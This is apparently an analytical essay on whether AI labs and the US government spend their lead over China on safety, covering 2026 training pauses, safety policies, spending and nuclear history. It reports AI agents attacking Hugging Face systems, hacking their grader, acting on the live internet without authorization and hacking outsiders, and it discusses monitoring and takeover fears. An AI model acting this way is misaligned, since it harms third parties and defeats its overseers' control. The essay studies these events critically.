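In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. According to Amodei's September essay, the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance, and individual agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

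In one of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company attributed this to "motivated reasoning". The model initially believed it was in a simulation and kept believing it after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

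Anthropic revealed on September 1 that it too had paused some training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause applied only to unreleased models and covered the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Anthropic also stopped outside testing of those models' hacking skills, and briefly stopped its own. It used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sealed test environments. Most of the training had resumed by September, though some risky environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

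Unlike the earlier delays, these pauses held up development itself. Neither company lost much ground to the other, because both paused at around the same time. But the companies were repairing a fault that had already done damage. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses and added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who played the AI in a war game, told Nolan that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were a good first step, and that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify.

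Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. They could return to their old jobs only when their teams had met specified security standards, and product teams stopped building new features in the meantime. The transfers began in April, the same month as the restricted release of Mythos Preview and three months before the Hugging Face attack, so the July incidents did not prompt them.

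After the incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. On September 12, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing.

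Nolan observes that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while taking care not to slow down so much that they lost customers to a more capable model. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Other companies did not visibly slow down. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Argon, the previous model in the series. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* that Carbon looked like a large leap, and complained that it had largely invalidated the review of Argon's safety documents he had just written.

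### Anthropic's steps in November 2026

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the steps Amodei announced on November 30 in his second essay on pacing. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if the work wasn't good enough by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse, and the pause had delayed some launches.

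Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were making the same move, including some of its most senior capability leaders. The company would also try a 14-day waiting period.

| Step | What it held up | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay, at least six weeks | The next generation of models | Research on capabilities |
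| Pause in general release | Sales of new frontier models | Training, and use inside Anthropic |
| 14-day waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | The same research with older models |
| Staff transfers | Capability work those people would have done | The rest of the capability teams' work |

Of these steps, the staff transfers may be the biggest sacrifice, because people are hard to replace and the first group moved indefinitely. The six-week pretraining delay had a smaller effect than its length suggests because, as Lifland points out, Anthropic continued its research and development during that time. Using its model of AI progress, his group estimates that the delay set back dangerous capabilities by only days.

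The waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic may use such a model for other purposes during the 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer period on the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude before AI reaches the most dangerous level, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers per hour, and had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After the second essay, he revised that figure to 85.

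Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused the pretraining delay. He called six weeks "very substantial", given how close the American companies are to each other. The day before, CA23 (2026) had argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic's real plan was to race to the most capable AI it could control and only then use its lead to work on alignment, when that lead would probably be less than a month. If Anthropic's lead was already that short, losing the full six weeks would have put it in second place. Either the company was willing to risk that, or it expected to lose much less than six weeks because its research was continuing.

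A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised the less flattering possibility that Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule this out. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using so public a promise to hide that it was still racing, someone inside would probably expose it. A third pointed out that the staff transfers were a sacrifice, whatever one thought of the delay.

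Anthropic was also under pressure from its old allies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on November 19, the day it went public, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The essay addressed some of their complaints.

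The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Many things affect a share price on any given day, but the rise suggests that a delay of this size is not very expensive for a company whose customers and shareholders expect it to be careful.

Anthropic also had a secret to protect. Nolan mentions rumors that weekend that it had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A company with such a model has an urgent reason to make the model's weights harder to steal, regardless of how far ahead it is. This explanation is compatible with Amodei's statement that no incident had caused the delay, since a discovery is not an incident.

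### What Anthropic says it has given up

To back up his claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up some of its commercial lead, Amodei linked in November to a longer defense he had written in October. He wrote it in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine ways Anthropic's conduct contradicted its talk of pacing. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets Amodei's defense and Calvin's list side by side.

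Amodei's list includes Anthropic's support for the California AI safety law SB 53, its unusually strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of Mythos, a dispute with the US Defense Department, its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He said these had cost the company a great deal and far outweighed Calvin's examples.

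Most of these actions involved some sacrifice or risk, but few involved delay. The stock meant giving up money, the Chinese customers and the defense dispute meant losing or risking sales, and the California law carried a political risk. Only Mythos was delayed, and the delay affected its release, not the research. A company can accept all these losses and risks and still develop its next model as fast as before. The money would count as spending a lead on safety only if it would otherwise have gone into capabilities.

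Calvin's list, by contrast, begins with four things that directly affect speed. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, devotes a massive amount of computing power to speeding up its own AI research, and lets Claude lead 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That is a reasonable defense against the charge of hypocrisy, but it implies that Anthropic was using its position to go faster until at least the summer of 2026.

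Other items concerned Anthropic's written safety policy and its dealings with Washington. Amodei defended the policy, saying it needed flexibility, and admitted that Anthropic could have handled its dealings with Washington better. One item was a letter to Congress saying that the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a faulty test setup. Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

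Mowshowitz thinks both lists are accurate. He accepts that the items on Amodei's list required substantial sacrifices and doesn't believe they were schemes, though he thinks other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced the company's decision in several cases. In December, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) restated his verdict that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

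They disagree more deeply about whether Anthropic needs to be in front. Amodei calls his strategy a race to the top, in which a careful company shows that good practices are possible and competitors copy them to avoid losing recruits and customers. He says this works better from first place, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argues that if a company in second place can still raise the industry's standards, Anthropic could spend its whole domestic lead on safety and lose only part of its influence. According to Calvin's list, though, Anthropic had commented that fall that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will never think it can give up its lead over an American competitor.

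### Distance from China or evidence of danger

There is no clear sign that the lead over China grew before the caution of late 2026, as it should have if a growing lead had caused that caution. CAISI and Epoch AI disagreed about whether the gap was widening. The rough figures from Anthropic in May and Amodei in November show no change large enough to explain why companies paused after continuing through every earlier year.

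The evidence of danger changed much more. In September, Amodei cited AI's growing role in AI research and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons for wanting to slow down. He did not cite a longer lead. He feared that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

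An outside estimate supports the first reason. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. In November, a few weeks before it announced the waiting period, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

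The Hugging Face attack cannot have started the change of mind by itself, because Anthropic had called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development in June, a month earlier, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. By then the company had seen what Mythos Preview could do to other people's software, and its engineers had been moving to security work since April. But it had asked only for an option, and the actual pauses in training came after agents had attacked real systems.

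The episodes can be compared by how far away China seemed and how much evidence of danger the companies had.

| Episode | What companies did | China's apparent distance | Evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4, 2022–23 | Delayed release by seven or eight months | No close rival | Mostly predictions |
| Bing and Bard, 2023 | Hurried | No close rival | Mostly predictions |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Hurried | Several months or more | Limited |
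| After R1, early 2025 | Hurried | Suddenly close | Limited |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Delayed release by two months | Several months | Flaws found in major software |
| Training pauses, summer 2026 | Paused some training for weeks | Several months | Attacks on real systems |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delayed pretraining and releases | Several months | The same attacks, and faster AI research |

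The most useful comparison is between May 2024 and the summer of 2026. In 2024, OpenAI cut its testing to a week to get ahead of Google, and in 2026 it stopped some of its training for two weeks. China was several months behind both times, but the evidence of danger was far stronger in 2026. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also slow down when the hazard rises high enough, whatever their lead.

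The first row fits less well. OpenAI and Anthropic held models back in 2022 based on little more than their own predictions, when no Chinese company was close. Supporters of the chip argument could fairly cite both delays as examples of a comfortable lead allowing caution. But Google and Microsoft rushed in early 2023, when they were just as far ahead of China.

Seven episodes are also a very small sample, and much else changed between 2024 and 2026. The companies became far richer, two of them prepared to go public, and more than a thousand employees signed a letter. Politics may have mattered too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that power in Washington was about to change hands and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects regulation has a reason to show restraint first and to help write the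 rules.

A lead may still have been necessary, even if danger was the trigger. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post made this case, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder, that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind as a result, and that the American companies therefore worried less about them catching up. Amodei gives this view some support in his second essay, where, according to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. An executive who doubted that advantage might have seen the same attacks and kept training.

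No episode so far shows whether AI companies need a lead in order to slow down, because they have never had strong evidence of danger and a close Chinese rival at the same time. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 came closest to the second condition, but no swarm of agents had attacked anyone by then. If a Chinese company caught up while American models were still breaking out of their test environments, the response of OpenAI and Anthropic would show whether they had needed the lead.

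## What AI companies have pledged and budgeted for safety

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on what they will do as their models become more dangerous, and all three policies take competitors into account. Only Anthropic's commits the company to delay because it is ahead, and that commitment applies only if it leads every rival, including American ones. Few figures on safety spending are public. OpenAI made the largest promise, in 2023, and people who worked on it say the company didn't keep it.

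### Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the precautions each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the precautions in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. But a footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

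In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

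The current version took effect on July 8, 2026. It separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix lists commitments that depend on competitors, including one headed "Anthropic in the lead". That commitment applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic then commits to having a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delaying development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

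No other company has come as close to turning Amodei's argument into a rule. The promise covers both development and release. It ends when the lead ends, and so would Amodei's rule for democracies.

But the promise depends on Anthropic's lead over every competitor. If OpenAI is two months behind, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, even if China is three years behind. So chip controls alone can't bring the promise into force. The policy also doesn't define "soon" or "significant" in months, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. Because the evidence has to be clear, Anthropic isn't bound by the promise when it is uncertain about a rival's unreleased models.

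A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In the policy's example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, and a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

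Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic was relying on what it expected from future models when it said in November that it had met this threshold. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The promise also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so its first condition may already hold. Zinner notes that the filing gives no names or dates for the future models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the condition holds.

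Anthropic has also committed to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and to delay until it can, if every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. If a close competitor is careless, Anthropic has not promised to delay, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. In his November essay, Amodei said more broadly that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That statement applies regardless of what competitors do, but nobody outside the company could verify whether Anthropic had changed its mind.

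### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Both requirements apply whether or not OpenAI is ahead of its rivals.

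OpenAI could weaken these requirements in response to a competitor, however. When it announced the framework, it said it "may adjust" them if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision when it appeared.

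In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for hacking. The company paused work on Astra, as the framework required. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and began to rewrite it. In May, OpenAI had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Because such policies are voluntary, a company can change them whatever they say about competitors.

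Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no provision for delaying when the company is ahead. The company writes that some of its precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Before releasing a model that could be misused, it considers what other public models can already do. It reasons that if they are equally capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. A company that reaches a dangerous capability first cannot make this argument, because no comparable model is available. Google DeepMind therefore has to be more careful when it leads, but only about release. To develop a model further, it must secure the model's weights adequately, and it may judge what is adequate by how well similar models are secured.

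OpenAI also promised, in its April 2018 charter, to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building AGI first, if that project was safety-conscious and shared its values. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that keeps this promise leaves the race, which reduces the pressure on the leader. But OpenAI decides which rivals qualify, and it has never announced that one does.

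### What each kind of promise does in a race

Anthropic's lead promise applies only while the company is ahead, so it lapses whenever a rival gets close, even if that rival is very careful. OpenAI's safeguards apply whether or not it is ahead, but it can weaken them if a rival is careless, even if that rival is well behind.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead of everyone | Delays until it can argue that risk is contained | Full safeguards; halts development at Critical | Full safeguards before release |
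| Close rivals, all careful | Matches their precautions, delaying if necessary | The same | The same |
| A close rival is careless | Promises no delay | May weaken safeguards, but stays above the rival | May treat its own release as adding little risk |

A Chinese company could trigger OpenAI's exception even while eight months behind, by releasing a model with High hacking capability and almost no safeguards. OpenAI would still have the better model, but it could question whether its own restrictions on the older level of capability achieved anything. Chip controls might prevent or at least delay this by keeping careless developers below the dangerous level for longer.

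Chip controls could help bring into effect Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, which applies only if *all* the competitors at the highest level are careful. Few Chinese labs publish safety results, so a Chinese lab at that level would probably prevent the promise from applying. If chip controls kept Chinese labs below that level, the promise would depend only on the American companies' precautions.

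Removing one competitor supports the chip argument, but only to a limited extent. If five competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be 33 percent. With four competitors, it would be 41 percent. The American companies would still have to be careful, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

### OpenAI's fifth

A company can also spend its lead by moving resources to safety. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. The company had released GPT-4 four months earlier and was ahead of its American rivals as well as China, so the pledge was a good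 test of how a leading company uses its advantage.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had in July 2023. The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because the company was growing fast and planned to use the pledged compute over four years. If OpenAI's total compute tripled each year, the pledged amount would be under 7 percent of the total in 2024 and about 2 percent in 2025.

The team published its best-known result that December. People will eventually have to supervise systems smarter than themselves, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older. GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model and came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but it did worse than when it was trained on correct answers.

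Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and had found it harder and harder to get its research done. He added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

Later that month, Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised compute, according to half a dozen people familiar with it. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although it was using far less than 20 percent. In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it actually got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

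OpenAI told a group of US senators in the summer of 2024 that the 20 percent had always been meant for safety work across the company, not for one team. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the new team and the compute for "this effort" in the same sentence. Most of the people who described the shortfall are anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms, but Leike made his complaint under his own name. If the estimate of 1 to 2 percent is right, a company with a clear lead gave its main long-term safety project at most a tenth of the compute the public would have thought it was promising.

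### Staff, computing power and papers

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in the journal Science that large technology companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory got a similar figure, about 2 percent, for papers published from 2017 to 2022.

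These percentages cover the whole research field, including universities, and are several years old. A company's papers are an even poorer guide to its spending, because companies have commercial reasons to publish safety findings and keep capability findings secret. In April 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Such delays would raise the share of its published work devoted to safety even if its safety budget stayed the same.

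Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on related work such as policy. He based these totals partly on organizations' websites and partly on guesses about how many people at each company worked on safety, so they could easily be wrong by a hundred or more. The totals also depend on what counts as safety work, since a count that includes everyone who filters harmful requests or guards a data center will be much larger than one limited to alignment researchers.

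The most informative staff figure for 2026 is the number of people Anthropic transferred in November. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at more than 100 and doesn't mention the dozens who had already moved. Neither account gives the size of the teams they left. If 150 people moved, that would be 15 percent of a capability staff of 1,000 but only 5 percent of a staff of 3,000. Some of those who moved will be protecting Anthropic's models from theft, which the company has commercial reasons to do anyway.

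The clearest recent figure for computing power spent on safety comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, it introduced monitoring that checks every token, or piece of text, that a model processes during training, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Constantin, this adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed, and OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on its more capable models. That is 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of ordinary work, so monitoring takes about a sixth of the total computing power for the work it covers, not "a fifth of the machine", as she describes it.

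That still takes a large, continuing share of compute that OpenAI could have used to train models faster. But it came three years after the Superalignment pledge and has a different purpose. Monitoring can catch a model that misbehaves, while the 2023 team wanted to find out how to build models that behave well in the first place.

### Safety work that cannot be counted separately

Companies can object that all these figures miss most of their safety work, because it is part of ordinary development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety measures at every stage. Researchers keep models in sealed environments, then test their alignment, monitor them closely during use inside the company, and add protections against misuse for the public release. Much of this work also improves the product, so no budget could correctly divide an engineer's salary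 between safety and product development.

This is a good reason to distrust low estimates of total safety work. It matters less for judging whether a company is spending its lead on safety, because companies would probably do work that customers want even in a close race. When they want to, companies can count much of the work that slows them down or brings in no revenue. OpenAI, for example, named a percentage in 2023 and again, for its monitoring, in 2026.

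The objection also makes a cut in safety work hard to detect, because outsiders see the same reorganization whether it strengthens the work or weakens it. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, it said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research. In October 2024 it also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a similar dispute. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Spreading safety staff through a company may make their work more effective by putting them closer to the people who build the models. It may also leave nobody with the authority or computing power to pursue a question that the product teams don't care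 about.

### What the spending has achieved

Safety spending has produced measurable results against misuse. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on October 6, after comparing the system with several months of outsiders' attempts to get past its biological weapons filters.

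Progress on alignment is harder to demonstrate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other barriers would probably stop the harm if both claims were wrong. It is least confident about the barriers, and thinks it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned in all situations and nobody knew it.

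METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 with access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public. Its best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing the withheld examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

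Limited capability protects against catastrophe, but Anthropic's safety budget didn't produce that protection, and each new generation of models reduces it. METR's judgment doesn't mean that alignment training has failed, since a model too weak to cause a catastrophe can't be used to test whether its training would have prevented one. But it weakens the case for what Mowshowitz calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the view that a company can make AI safe through careful work at close to full speed. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for future ones.

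The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On November 30, 2026, the day Amodei published his second essay on pacing, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web reported that they suggested using perplexity as a measure,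 an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it picked at random from eight options, and raising that probability to 1 in 4 lowers the perplexity to 4. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity that no company's model could go below without the required safeguards.

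The measure is appealing because it yields a single number, anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it easily, and it falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power. But it doesn't directly show how a model compares with people. In a 2022 experiment by the safety organization Redwood Research, people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, which were far less capable than people at most other things.

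Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A model improves at predicting text mainly during pretraining. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and act as an agent, often without improving its text prediction. A company could therefore stop at the agreed perplexity and keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents learned to target their grader.

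If the companies could agree on a better measure, a common limit would let the American companies use their shared lead over China, and not only their much shorter leads over each other. Neither their separate policies nor the voluntary White House accord does this.

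## How the US government has used its leads

The US government could have required all American developers to slow down, letting them use part of their shared lead over China for safety work. By early December 2026 it had not done so. It had asked companies to test, secure and report on their models, mostly voluntarily, while presidents of both parties tried to extend the lead. Historians have studied how the United States acted when it previously led in a dangerous technology.

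### Leads in the nuclear arms race

The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. Richard Rhodes's 1986 history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* describes how an American intelligence team reached Strasbourg in November 1944 and found papers that ended this fear, showing that German physicists had barely got past early experiments. The project did not slow down. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up, but the others stayed and tested a bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later testified that they had never worked harder than in those last months. The war with Japan was still going on, and the bomb was almost finished.

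For the next four years no other country had the bomb, and at first the United States didn't hurry. It had about 9 bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and it treated the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, as a distant project. Reactor trouble and the departure of many scientists explain this better than caution does, though it is also how a comfortable leader would behave if the chip argument is right. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the United States had about 170. A committee of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer argued that these were enough to deter the Soviets from using a hydrogen bomb, but in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the weapon to go ahead. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in his 1976 book *The Advisors* that the country could safely have waited.

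The "missile gap" episode is a clearer case of a country that kept building weapons while ahead. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Within weeks of taking office, his defense secretary told reporters there was no gap, and in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In his 1980 study *Politics and Force Levels*, Desmond Ball traces that number largely to bargaining among the White House, the Air Force and Congress.

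American leaders also tried to use their nuclear lead for restraint. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed at the United Nations that an international authority take over dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs given up first, and the plan failed. Historians still disagree about how sincere the offer was, and the United States began a new series of bomb tests 17 days after making it. That summer Congress also moved the bomb program from the Army to a civilian commission, but this did not slow the work. In 1958 President Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests, partly because his science advisers expected a test ban to preserve the American advantage. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

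Baruch and Eisenhower were both prepared to accept limits that would also bind the Soviet Union. This is closer to bargaining with a lead than to spending it on safety alone.

The comparison with AI is loose. An atomic bomb mainly threatens the enemy, while a misaligned AI system could harm the country that built it, so an AI leader has a selfish reason for caution that Truman lacked. The government also owned the bomb program, so it could have ordered the work slowed, and no other American program was two months behind.

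### From the Biden order to the AI Action Plan

In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies, including advanced chips. It had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

The Biden administration added safety rules while it widened the lead. Its executive order of October 30, 2023, came two weeks after the second round of chip export controls. The order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations tell the government how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. No known model had been trained with that much compute at the time, and the order gave the government no new power to delay one that was.

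The order's timing fits the idea that a government is freer to regulate when its country has a comfortable lead. The newsletter Navigating AI Risks argued in 2023 that the United States was far enough ahead to introduce guardrails even if they stifled innovation, partly because the chip controls would keep China from training the next generation of models. But the order followed a year of public alarm about ChatGPT and its successors, which would have put pressure on any administration to act.

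President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous July, so a shrinking lead can't explain it, even though DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal. On January 23, a new order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI.

Vice President JD Vance expressed the same view at an international AI summit in Paris that February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. A long enough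 lead is supposed to let the United States pause without China overtaking it.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Most of its roughly 90 recommended actions would speed up AI, for example by cutting regulation and making it easier to build data centers. Some concern safety, though none of these would make developers wait. They include research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and testing by CAISI of frontier models for national security risks.

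### China in the debates over state laws

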